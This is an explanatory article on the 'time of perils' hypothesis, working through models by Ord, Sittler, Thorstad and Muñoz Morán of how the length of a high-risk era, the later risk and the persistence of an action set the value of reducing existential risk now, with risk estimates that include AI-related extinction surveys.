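# How long existential risk stays high, and what that means for reducing it now

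## What a period of high existential risk is

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Some philosophers and scientists think this risk is far higher now than for most of human history, and that it will fall to a lasting low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Philosophers call this claim the time of perils hypothesis. This hypothesis affects how much effort people should put into preventing a catastrophe today, because the value of surviving this century depends partly on how dangerous later centuries will be.

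The usual definition, from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk*, covers both the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its prospects. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, lists extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Because the damage must be permanent, even a war that killed 99% of all people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt what it destroyed. Formal models usually simplify the definition by counting only extinction.

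### Risk per century and the chance of survival

Risk per century, written r, is the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century if none has happened before. If r is constant, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N, and the cumulative risk, or the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time, is 1 − (1 − r)^N. If r changes from century to century, the chance of surviving all N centuries is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

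Take a risk of 20% per century, the figure that David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, adopts to represent a pessimistic view. To find the yearly risk p, set the chance of surviving 100 years equal to 80%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.8, so p = 1 − 0.8^(1/100) ≈ 0.0022.

That is about 0.22% a year, or 1 in 450. Dividing 20% by 100 gives 0.2%, which is slightly too low. A yearly risk of 0.2% adds up to only 18% over a century, because each year's risk applies only to the worlds in which humanity has survived until then. Such conversions are easy to get wrong. An archived encyclopedia entry, *Global catastrophic risk*, lists a 1996 estimate by the philosopher John Leslie of 30% over five centuries and converts it to around 9% per century. The correct figure, assuming constant risk, is about 6.9% per century.

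Because existential risk compounds, humanity is unlikely to survive for long if the risk stays high. At 20% per century, humanity has a 33% chance of lasting five centuries and an 11% chance of lasting ten. At 1% per century, it has a 90% chance of lasting ten centuries, but only a 37% chance of lasting a hundred.

### Where the idea comes from

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history" and wrote that if people act wisely for a few centuries, "humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) traces this claim through Parfit's work and points out that his books assert it without arguing for it.

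The other name, the "time of perils", comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale blue dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined many planets on which intelligent beings discover science and, almost at once, the means to destroy themselves. Some of these civilisations limit what their members may do and "safely pass through" this time, while others perish. Sagan thought humanity had gained power much faster than wisdom.

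Ord adopted this diagnosis and calls the period the Precipice. He dates its start to the first atomic test in 1945, because from then on humanity posed a greater threat to itself than nature did. The period ends when people reduce the risk to a level they can sustain for a very long time, or when an existential catastrophe occurs.

"Hinge of history" and "time of perils" overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. MacAskill defines the hinge by influence, meaning how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at a given time. An extremely dangerous century could give people little influence if they could do nothing about the danger. MacAskill also builds a vast future population into the claim that we live at the hinge. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this changes Parfit's subject, because Parfit had in mind a time when survival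 is in doubt, and anyone who knew that humanity would fill the galaxy would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. The time of perils hypothesis concerns danger in Parfit's sense, and specifically *unusual* danger. MacAskill notes that if the risk is high and will stay high forever, humanity cannot expect a long future, which removes the main reason for thinking it enormously important to reduce extinction risk.

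### How long its proponents expect it to last

Writers usually put the length of the period at a few centuries. Sagan wrote of "a few centuries in the history of a 4.5-billion-year-old planet", and put the chance of landing in them at random at less than 1 in 10 million, which implies a period of less than 450 years. Thorstad, who doubts the hypothesis, uses "several centuries" when stating it. Ord writes that the period is "unlikely to last more than a small number of centuries", and he spoke of "a handful of centuries" in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks it "quite likely" that the rate of catastrophe "approaches zero within a few centuries if civilization survives".

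Ord and Shulman sound as if they agree, but they are answering different questions. Ord's claim follows largely from arithmetic. At his estimate of one in six per century, humanity has only an even chance of lasting another 380 years or so, and the period must therefore end fairly soon "one way or another": either people reduce the risk or it destroys them. This leaves open how long the danger would continue if humanity kept on surviving it. Shulman's few centuries are conditional on survival, and they rest on a forecast of protective technologies. In formal models, the length of the high-risk period, N, is also the number of centuries for which risk stays high so long as humanity survives. Anyone who plugs Ord's "small number of centuries" in for N is therefore counting the possibility of extinction as evidence that safety is near. (Ord does think that humanity could make itself safe in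 this century or the next few, but that is a separate claim and needs separate support.)

Ord's arithmetic also depends on his estimate of the risk. He granted in the interview that someone who puts the risk at 1% per century could expect the period to go on "for a very long time, perhaps". At that level, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years.

### Estimates of the present risk

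Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe of any kind this century at around one in six. His best guess for the twentieth century is about one in a hundred, and he expects the next century to be riskier than this one if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. On his view, r rises during the period, so the constant r in the models is a simplification.

A second well-known figure comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, for which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford for their best guesses. The median guess for human extinction before 2100 was 19%, or about 20% per century. This is higher than Ord's figure, even though it leaves out collapse and dystopia. Among individual causes, weapons built with molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent AI had the highest medians, at 5% each. Sandberg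 and Bostrom called the survey informal and told readers to take it "with a grain of salt". For instance, they had dropped blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

In 2003 Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the chance that civilisation collapses by 2100 at 50%. Thorstad sets this figure beside the other two, but people might recover from a collapse, so it is not an estimate of existential risk and should not be averaged with them.

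All of these estimates are judgements, because humanity has never gone extinct and there is no frequency to measure. Ord acknowledges this but gives a number anyway, because readers could take a phrase like "a grave risk" to mean anything from 1% to 99%. Even the risk from a single well-documented crisis is hard to estimate. President Kennedy thought the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war, while his adviser Paul Nitze said 10%. Ord, with decades of declassified evidence, puts it at 10% to 50%. He stresses that the existential risk is this figure multiplied by the chance that such a war would end humanity, which is far from certain. According to Wiblin and colleagues, MacAskill disagrees with Ord even though the two have worked together and know each other's arguments, and puts the existential risk this century below 1%.

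Newer estimates mostly concern AI, one of several sources of the risk. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, replied that such a figure is not based on data. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it". An earlier forecasting tournament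 put the chance of extinction from AI over the whole century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and malicious uses of AI as possible causes of human extinction within 75 years. The commission considered the probability low, UA.NEWS reported in *ШІ та ядерна війна можуть призвести до вимирання людства до 2100 року*.

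Comparing a risk estimate for a decade with one for a century requires care. A constant 10% per decade would come to 65% per century, but a danger that arrives with one new technology need not recur every ten years. The estimates show that many informed people put the present risk at several per cent or more, but they do not determine r to within a factor of ten.

### How low the risk could fall

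The clearest example of a low level of risk is the natural risk humanity faced before it could destroy itself. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high that risk could have been, using only how long humans have survived. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so a rate that high is almost certainly wrong. Ruling out every rate that gives less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long lowers the bound to 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers it by another factor of ten. The last two columns below are calculated from the yearly bounds.

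| Record of survival | Chance of that record at the bound | Yearly risk below | Risk per century below | Even chance of lasting at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | 10,000 years |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 60,000 years |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% | 600,000 years |

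Only species that survive can study their own past, so their record could look reassuring however dangerous that past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this concern with several models of how long a species takes to become capable of studying its past. When that ability arrives by a single chance step, correcting for survivorship moves the bounds by less than a factor of two, because the survivors in a very dangerous world would be the species that developed the ability early, and they would look back on a short history. The bounds fail only if the ability takes an almost fixed time, close to 200,000 years, to develop, which the researchers find implausible.

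A more practical limit is that the argument covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. It does not show that we are safe from nuclear or biological weapons, which our ancestors did not face. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that a natural disaster might do more harm to a fragile modern civilisation than it did to scattered bands of early humans.

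Even so, Ord's one in six is about 1,400 times the tightest of these bounds. But the later risk, r_l, which is the risk per century after the high-risk period ends, may differ from the natural rate. It could easily be higher, because it includes any human-made danger that persists. It could also be lower, and Shulman expects it to be, because he thinks technology will protect people from natural disasters too. Writers who call the later risk "low" can therefore mean 1% per century or nearly zero.

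The value of reducing risk today depends on how long the high-risk period lasts, how high the risk is afterwards, and the persistence of the action, meaning how long it keeps lowering risk. Suppose the risk during the period is one in six per century. Humanity then has a 58% chance of surviving a period of three centuries and a 16% chance of surviving one of ten. If humanity survives the period and the risk afterwards is 1 in 8,700 per century, it has an 89% chance of lasting another thousand centuries. If the later risk is 1% per century, that chance is about 1 in 23,000. An action that halves the risk for one century raises the chance of surviving the three-century period from 58% to 64%, and an action that halves it in all three centuries raises that chance to 77%.

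## How the length of the danger sets the value of reducing risk now

Writers on existential risk compare ways of reducing it by how many more centuries humanity can expect to have if someone acts than if nobody does. Their unit is v, the value of one century of human existence. In the simplest case, the danger never ends.

### Danger that never ends

Toby Ord built the basic model in an unpublished note. Sittler (2018) reported and extended it in *The expected value of the long-term future*, a manuscript that later papers cite under the name Thomas Adamczewski. Thorstad (2022) adopted the model from Ord and Sittler in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and *High risk, low reward* is a later version of his argument. Muñoz Morán lists the model's assumptions in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. Every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r. Nothing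 of value happens after extinction. An action removes a fraction f of the risk in this century only, and the century is the shortest unit of time.

If a century counts only when humanity survives to the end of it, the Nth century contributes v(1 − r)^N, and the expected value of the world's future, V[W], is

V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Each term is 1 − r times the one before, so the sum is the first term divided by r. The future is worth four centuries at a risk of 20% per century, 99 centuries at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%.

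Now suppose an action lowers this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive, it gains v for the century itself and then faces a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The value of the action, V[X], is therefore

V[X] = fr × v/r = fv.

The result does not depend on the risk r. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, with five centuries of value at stake, while halving a 2% risk adds one point, with fifty centuries at stake. Both are worth half a century. A higher risk means more danger to remove but less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly, so there is, in Ord's words as Sittler reports them, "no sweet spot between these extremes" of high and low risk.

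Since f cannot exceed 1, the action cannot be worth more than v. Making this century perfectly safe would add only one century on average, because the next century would be just as dangerous as this one would have been. Ord thought such gains were roughly in proportion to the effort. To halve the risk, people might have to give up new technologies or live under much stronger surveillance.

This result conflicts with a simpler calculation behind many informal arguments for reducing existential risk. Sittler, following Ord, calls this calculation the trivial model. It multiplies A, the value of humanity reaching its full potential, by 1 − R, where R is the total risk of failing to get there. If A is worth a million centuries, cutting R by two percentage points is worth 20,000 centuries. But R covers all the risk humanity will ever face, and it is easy to confuse it with this century's risk.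 Removing a tenth of a 20% risk this century makes the century two percentage points safer. If every later century also carries a 20% risk, though, the action barely improves humanity's chance of reaching the distant future, and it is worth 0.1v.

Reducing risk can be very valuable even if its value is capped at that of one century. Muñoz Morán values a year of the world in 2023 at roughly 8 billion people times 0.85 of a year in full health, which makes a century worth about 680 billion healthy years of life. Removing one ten-thousandth of this century's risk would then be worth 68 million healthy years, even if the danger never ended. Thorstad considers a much weaker action, worth a trillionth of a century's value. Using Muñoz Morán's estimate, that is about eight months of one healthy life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. Which example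 is fairer depends on how much risk a given effort can remove, which is an input to the model.

Thorstad argues against the stronger claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value, which he calls the astronomical value thesis. If risk is constant and an action affects only one century, the thesis is false. The future may be enormously valuable when r is tiny, but the action is still worth at most v.

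### Fractions and percentage points

So far f has been the fraction of the existing risk that an action removes. Suppose instead that f is the number of percentage points it removes. Survival is still worth v/r, so the action is worth fv/r. Taking a tenth of a percentage point off the risk is then worth 0.005v when the risk is 20%, 0.05v when it is 2% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%, so the same reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. The action's value still cannot exceed v, because f cannot be larger than the existing risk r.

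Which measure is better depends on how much effort it takes to reduce risk at different levels. Sittler prefers fractions, because a percentage point of risk should be much harder to remove when very few remain. That seems right for most dangers, but it does not follow that the same effort always removes the same fraction. A post on the EA Forum's *Existential Risk* page argues that a large risk is likely to be neglected, in which case a little extra work could have a large effect.

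In the constant-risk model, a higher risk makes an hour's work more valuable only if the hour removes a larger *fraction* of a large risk than of a small one. That may well be true if the risk is 20% because nobody has tried the obvious precautions. But if the risk is that high because the precautions have failed, the fraction is probably smaller, and pessimism about the risk makes the work look less valuable.

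### A future that grows more valuable

Later centuries may hold more people, who live longer and better lives, and survival would then be worth more than the model has allowed. There is a short way to work out how much more. Humanity can reach a later century only by surviving this one. An action that raises this century's chance of survival from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r therefore multiplies the chance of reaching *every* century by the same factor, 1 + fr/(1 − r). It follows that

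V[X] = V[W] × fr/(1 − r),

whatever happens to value, or to risk, in later centuries.

If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, then V[W] = v(1 − r)/r^2 and the action is worth fv/r. If value grows quadratically, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the present one, then V[W] = v(1 − r)(2 − r)/r^3 and the action is worth fv(2 − r)/r^2. *High risk, low reward* adds cubic growth, which could describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at a fixed speed. The table gives Thorstad's figures for an action that removes 10% of this century's risk, with an added row for constant value.

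| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes the action more valuable at every level of risk, but far more so when the risk is low. Cubic growth multiplies the action's value by about 600 if the risk is 20% per century, and by 750 billion if it is 0.02%. At 20%, humanity can expect to last only four more centuries, so it will probably not survive long enough for growth to add much value. If growth starts late, humanity is even less likely to benefit. For example, if expansion into space begins only after ten centuries and the risk stays at 20% throughout, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving to begin it.

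Exponential growth in value can offset a high constant risk if it is fast enough and never stops. At a risk of 20% per century, value would have to grow by 25% per century, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Each century would then contribute as much to the expected total as the one before, and the sum would have no limit. Thorstad finds indefinite exponential growth implausible. World income per head, starting from $12,000 and growing at 2.1% a year, would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Sittler makes a similar point about population, which physics limits to roughly cubic growth in the long run.

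Population growth that only offsets the risk for a limited time has a modest effect on the value of reducing risk now. Sittler takes a risk of 10% per century and lets population grow by 11% per century, just enough to cancel the risk, for fifteen centuries. He reports that halving this century's risk would then add about eight centuries' worth of life at today's population. The printed calculation leaves out a factor of r, the 10% risk, and his formula actually gives 0.8 of a century.

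### Danger that ends after N centuries

Constant risk is a bold assumption about the distant future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, illustrates this with the extinction risk of 0.1% a year that the Stern Review on the economics of climate change used for discounting. If that rate never changed, the risk would be about 9.5% per century, and humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years, which the critique considers much too low. It also points out that humanity faces some dangers, called transition risks, only once. For example, artificial superintelligence might kill everyone when it arrives, but if people survive its arrival, the danger may not persist.

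Thorstad agrees that the pessimist's best hope is for the danger to end. In his second model, risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a later risk of r_l per century for good. Once humanity is through the high-risk period, its future is worth

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l,

which is the constant-risk formula with the lower risk in it. If r_l is 0.1%, V_SAFE is 999v. The value of the future today combines what humanity can expect during the danger with what it can expect afterwards:

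V[W] = [1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × V_SAFE.

Multiplying by fr/(1 − r), as before, gives the value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk:

V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_SAFE.

(*High risk, low reward* prints V[W] on the left of this last line, but it is the value of the action, as the 2022 paper has it.)

The first term is the extra value humanity can expect before the danger ends. It is always less than fv, so any astronomical value has to come from the second term, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. That extra chance is the probability that the action saves humanity this century, fr, multiplied by the probability that humanity then survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries without further help, (1 − r)^(N−1).

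With a risk of 20%, an action that removes a tenth of it, a high-risk period of five centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the first term is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^5) = 0.07. The second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8^4 × 999 = 8.18. Their sum is 8.3v after rounding, which matches Thorstad's table. Some of his other results appear below, with the chance of surviving the whole period added.

| Length of the high-risk period | Chance of surviving it | r_l = 1% | r_l = 0.1% | r_l = 0.01% |
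|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 1 in 70,000 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad's text gives a value of 160 centuries for a two-century period of high risk followed by a risk of 0.1%, but the table and the formula both give 16. The value is 160 when the later risk is 0.01%.

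Every extra century of danger multiplies the second term by 1 − r. Three more centuries roughly halve it when the risk is 20%, but halving it takes 69 more centuries when the risk is 1%. What counts as a "long" period of danger therefore depends on the risk during it. A lower risk afterwards can make up for a longer period of danger, but when the risk during the period is 20%, cutting the later risk to a tenth makes up for only about ten more centuries. If the danger lasts fifty centuries at that level, the second term adds almost nothing even with a later risk of 0.01%.

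To make the effect of length more intuitive, *High risk, low reward* compares a dangerous weekend with a dangerous year. In the first case you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but if you survive you will probably have a long and happy life. In the second you face the same daily risk for a whole year. Thorstad thinks it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, whereas someone facing the year should try to make it a happy one. The arithmetic supports him. Removing all of the first day's danger would raise the chance of surviving the weekend from 64% to 80%. It would raise the chance of surviving the year by a quarter too, but from roughly 4 in 10^36 to 5 in 10^36. (The comparison assumes that you can make only one day safer. Someone who could lower the risk on every day of the year would have more reason to try.)

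The later risk matters as much as the length, and the model's assumption about it is open to question. Thorstad lets r_l be low but never lets it fall towards zero. Muñoz Morán does the same in his version of this model, with a later risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. That is about 1% per century, the least favourable column in the table above. In a comment on the EA Forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, the commenter objects that humanity would then have only about a 1 in 10^43 chance of surviving another million years. In the commenter's view, this amounts to assuming that a long-lived, technologically advanced civilisation is impossible. If the risk keeps falling instead, V_SAFE can be far larger than any figure in the table, and with a steep enough fall it has no upper limit, although it is still multiplied by (1 − r)^(N−1).

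Growth in value matters much more if the danger ends than if it is permanent. Muñoz Morán calculates the value of removing 0.01% of the risk for five years, measured in years of the world as it was in 2023. Under permanent danger, this is worth 0.0005 of a year if value is constant and 0.34 if it grows cubically, a difference of about 700 times. If the danger ends, the figures are 0.009 and 54,600, a difference of about six million times, because humanity then has a fair chance of surviving into the centuries when growth has made life so valuable. A second, later period of high risk lowers the values by only about a fifth in his default case.

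### When a higher risk makes acting more valuable

Thorstad concludes that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If the danger is permanent, he is right when value grows or when actions remove fixed percentage points of risk, but pessimism makes no difference when value is constant and actions remove a fraction of the risk. It is harder to tell from his table whether he is also right when the danger ends, because he keeps r at 20% throughout.

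In Sittler's example with a lower risk, the danger lasts ten centuries at 10% per century, and the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century. He finds that halving this century's risk adds 19.5 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad's formula gives almost the same answer, 19.7. The formula gives 13.9 if the risk during those ten centuries is 20% per century, and only 4.6 if it is 1%. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth most at an intermediate risk.

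To find that point, take the part of the second term that depends on r, which is r(1 − r)^(N−1). For a period of two centuries or more, its derivative with respect to r is

(1 − r)^(N−1) − (N − 1)r(1 − r)^(N−2) = (1 − r)^(N−2) × (1 − Nr).

This is positive when r is below 1/N and negative when r is above it, so the peak is at r = 1/N. Up to that level, a higher risk makes the action more valuable, because there is more danger to remove now and humanity still has a reasonable chance of surviving the rest. Beyond it, the falling chance of surviving the later dangerous centuries matters more. The peak is at 50% for a period of two centuries, 20% for five, 10% for ten and 2% for fifty. (The first term of the formula always rises with r, but it is too small to move the peak much as long as V_SAFE is large.)

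The next table applies the formula to an action that removes 10% of this century's risk, with a later risk of 0.1%.

| Risk per century during the period | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0v | 1.0v | 0.9v | 0.7v |
| 2% | 2.0v | 1.9v | 1.7v | 0.8v |
| 5% | 4.8v | 4.1v | 3.2v | 0.5v |
| 10% | 9.0v | 6.6v | 3.9v | 0.2v |
| 20% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
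| 50% | 25v | 3.2v | 0.2v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts two centuries, someone who thinks the risk is 20% should value the action sixteen times as highly as someone who thinks it is 1%. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the pessimist should value the action much less than the optimist. Thorstad notes that the value of the future rises as the danger becomes shorter and milder, and writes that the "same trends" reappear in the value of reducing risk. This is true for the danger's length, but for its severity it is true only when r is above 1/N.

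A pessimist whose risk estimate is above the peak can still have more reason than an optimist to reduce risk now. When the danger lasts ten centuries, 20% is twice the peak, but the action is still worth three times as much as it is at 1%. It is worth more at 1% than at 20% only when the danger lasts more than about fifteen centuries. The same comparison applies to Ord, who puts this century's risk at one in six, and MacAskill, who puts it below 1%. Suppose both expected three centuries of danger followed by a later risk of 0.1%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 11.6v at Ord's figure and just under 1v at 1%. Ord's higher estimate would make the reduction worth less than it is at 1% only if he expected the danger to last more than about seventeen centuries.

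In the constant-risk model, pessimism about later centuries lowers the value of reducing risk now. The value of an action this century is fr multiplied by what humanity gains if it survives. A higher risk now increases fr without changing that gain, while a higher risk later reduces the gain. The model uses the same r for every century, so assuming a high risk now means assuming an equally high risk in all later centuries. If the danger lasts only one century, a high risk now no longer implies a high risk later. The action is then worth fr(v + V_SAFE), and doubling the risk doubles its value.

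This assumes that the action removes a given fraction of the risk. If it removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, the factor r disappears from the second term and only (1 − r)^(N−1) remains. A higher risk then lowers the value of the action for any period longer than one century, so Thorstad's conclusion holds at every level of risk, with no peak. Pessimism therefore strengthens the case for acting only if the danger is short compared with 1/r and the same effort removes more percentage points from a high risk than from a low one.

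The peak also limits how valuable the action can be when the danger lasts a long time. At the most favourable level of risk, the second term is about f × V_SAFE/(2.7N), so doubling the length roughly halves the best possible value. This decline is much slower than the one Thorstad finds at a fixed risk of 20%. He writes that as the period approaches fifty centuries, it becomes very hard to see how the action could be worth a great deal. This is correct at 20% per century, where removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth about half a century even if the later risk were only one in a million per century. At 2% per century, with the same fifty centuries of danger and the same later risk, it would be worth more than 700 centuries.

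## How long the effect of an action lasts

Suppose a vaccine programme stops a pandemic that would have killed everyone. The programme stops reducing risk once the pandemic is over, but everyone born afterwards owes their life to it. An inspection agency that keeps dangerous laboratories safe for 300 years lowers the risk in each of those centuries. Persistence is how long an action keeps lowering risk, so the agency has a persistence of 300 years and the programme only a few. How long humanity benefits from the programme depends on the dangers people face later.

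### Actions that stop working before the danger ends

Suppose a high-risk period has a total risk of 20%, the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century, and an action removes a tenth of the risk for as long as it works. If the period lasts one century, the action raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 82%. Humanity's future after the period is worth 999 centuries, so the extra two percentage points are worth about 20v.

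If the same total risk is spread evenly over ten centuries, each century carries a risk of 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2%. An action that removes a tenth of the risk in the first century only is worth 1.8v. If it removes a tenth of the risk in all ten centuries, it raises the chance of surviving the whole period from 80% to 81.8% and is worth about 18v. Making the danger last ten times as long therefore reduces the value of the short-lived action by about nine-tenths and that of the lasting action by less than a tenth.

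The next table varies how long the action's effect lasts. In the middle column, the risk ends after ten centuries, and in the right-hand column, it continues at 2.2% per century forever.

| How long the action works | Danger ends after ten centuries | Danger never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.8v | 0.1v |
| 5 centuries | 9.1v | 0.5v |
| 10 centuries | 18.3v | 0.9v |
| 20 centuries | 19.1v | 1.7v |
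| 100 centuries | 25.4v | 4.4v |
| For ever | 109v | 5.0v |

While the danger lasts, each extra century of protection adds about 1.8v. The eleventh century adds only 0.08v, because the risk has fallen to 0.1% by then and the action removes only a tenth of it. A permanent reduction is worth far more, 109v, but most of that gain comes from cutting the risk in the safe era by a tenth, and it takes hundreds of centuries to build up. An institution founded to get humanity through the danger therefore needs to last as long as the danger does, but making it last twice as long adds little.

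This example keeps the total risk fixed, but if the risk is instead 20% in every dangerous century, a longer danger also means a higher total risk. A lasting effect still makes up for most of the loss in value when the danger is moderately long. If the danger lasts two, five or ten centuries, removing a tenth of the risk throughout is worth 32v, 43v or 30v respectively, while removing a tenth in the first century alone is worth 16v, 8.3v or 2.8v. Over fifty centuries, however, even the lasting action is worth only 0.6v, because humanity would even then have just one chance in 20,000 of getting through. Except in such extreme cases, the length of the danger matters mainly when an action's effect fades before the danger does.

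### Persistence under permanent danger

If the danger never ends, even permanent protection may be worth little. Removing a fraction f of the risk in every century changes the value of the future from v(1 − r)/r to v[1 − (1 − f)r]/[(1 − f)r]. The difference between them is the value of the action:

V[X] = [f/(1 − f)] × v/r.

Thorstad finds in *High risk, low reward* that, at a risk of 20% per century, permanently removing a tenth of the risk is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently removing nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. Abolishing all risk for N centuries is worth only N centuries, because the danger then resumes. The value of a permanent reduction grows without limit as the fraction removed approaches 1, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would eliminate existential risk permanently. He also doubts that institutions founded today could "stand or spawn descendants millions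 of years hence". That doubt is reasonable for permanent protection, but if the danger ends after a few centuries, an institution needs to last only that long.

The formula extends to an action that works for M centuries:

V[X] = [f/(1 − f)] × (v/r) × [1 − (1 − (1 − f)r)^M].

The last bracket is the chance that a catastrophe happens within M centuries despite the action. With M = 1 the expression reduces to fv, and as M grows it approaches Thorstad's value for a permanent reduction. An action that removes a tenth of a 20% risk per century is worth 0.1v if its effect lasts one century, 0.35v if it lasts five and 0.48v if it lasts ten, compared with 0.56v if it is permanent. Each extra century adds less because protection in a later century helps only if humanity survives until then.

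### How long protection might last

In a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán made persistence a separate variable and measured time in years instead of centuries. He built 20 scenarios by combining five paths for the value of the future with four paths for risk. The value paths are constant, linear, quadratic, cubic, and logistic, in which growth levels off at a cap. The risk paths are constant risk, one dangerous era, two dangerous eras, and a gradual decline.

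Muñoz Morán's examples of persistence range from a law restricting the computing power used for AI, which the next government might repeal after five years, to a space shield that protects Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. He finds that, if risk and value stay constant, greater persistence can raise the value of an action up to 30-fold, with diminishing returns. He concludes that an extra year of protection adds much more value to an action that lasts one year than to one that lasts a hundred.

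This lesson depends on how high the risk is and how it changes over time. At a constant yearly risk of 0.22%, or 20% per century, the hundred-and-first year of protection is worth about 80% as much as the first. If the danger is temporary, each extra year of protection may be worth at least as much as the one before until the danger ends. In one of his worked examples, the yearly risk is 0.22% for a century and 0.01% after that, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and an action halves the risk. He values the action at 28.6 times the value of the present year, which corresponds to five years of protection. Under the same assumptions, fifty years of protection would be worth about 292 times the value of the present year, and a full century about 599 times. A second century of protection, after the danger had passed, would add only about 28 times that value.

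Muñoz Morán conjectures that the effect of an action is unlikely to last more than 50 years. He argues that some actions reduce risk greatly for a short time and others reduce it slightly for a long time, but few reduce it greatly for a long time. If he is right, even the most durable actions would cover half of a danger that lasts one century, and a twentieth of one that lasts ten. He calls this an empirical hypothesis and offers no data for it. His argument also applies only to large reductions, so it doesn't rule out a centuries-long effect from an action that removes 0.01% of the risk, the size he uses for his main results.

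An action's effect may also be shorter than it looks because someone else might have done the same thing later. Suppose a campaigner wins a safety law that lasts 50 years, and that without her another campaigner would have won the same law ten years later. She has then added only ten years of protection. If the later law would also have lasted 50 years, she has gained years 1 to 10 and lost years 51 to 60. If the danger lasts a century, with the same risk each year, the gain and the loss nearly cancel. If the danger ends within 50 years, years 51 to 60 are safe without the law, so no loss offsets her gain. Muñoz Morán raises the general problem in a footnote and leaves open how to measure persistence when someone else would have acted.

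### More than one dangerous era

Muñoz Morán also generalises the time of perils hypothesis into what he calls the great filter hypothesis, which says that humanity will pass through one or more eras of unusually high extinction risk, with low risk between them. The time of perils hypothesis is the case with a single era. If AI is the first filter, he suggests, later ones might include escaping the dying Sun or meeting hostile aliens. He considers the general hypothesis more plausible than the special case, which must be true because the general hypothesis allows for more possibilities.

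Under the default settings, a second era of high risk lowers the value of reducing risk now by only a fifth to a quarter. A later era reduces the value of everything after it by roughly the chance that humanity dies out during it, so an era that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving removes about a fifth.

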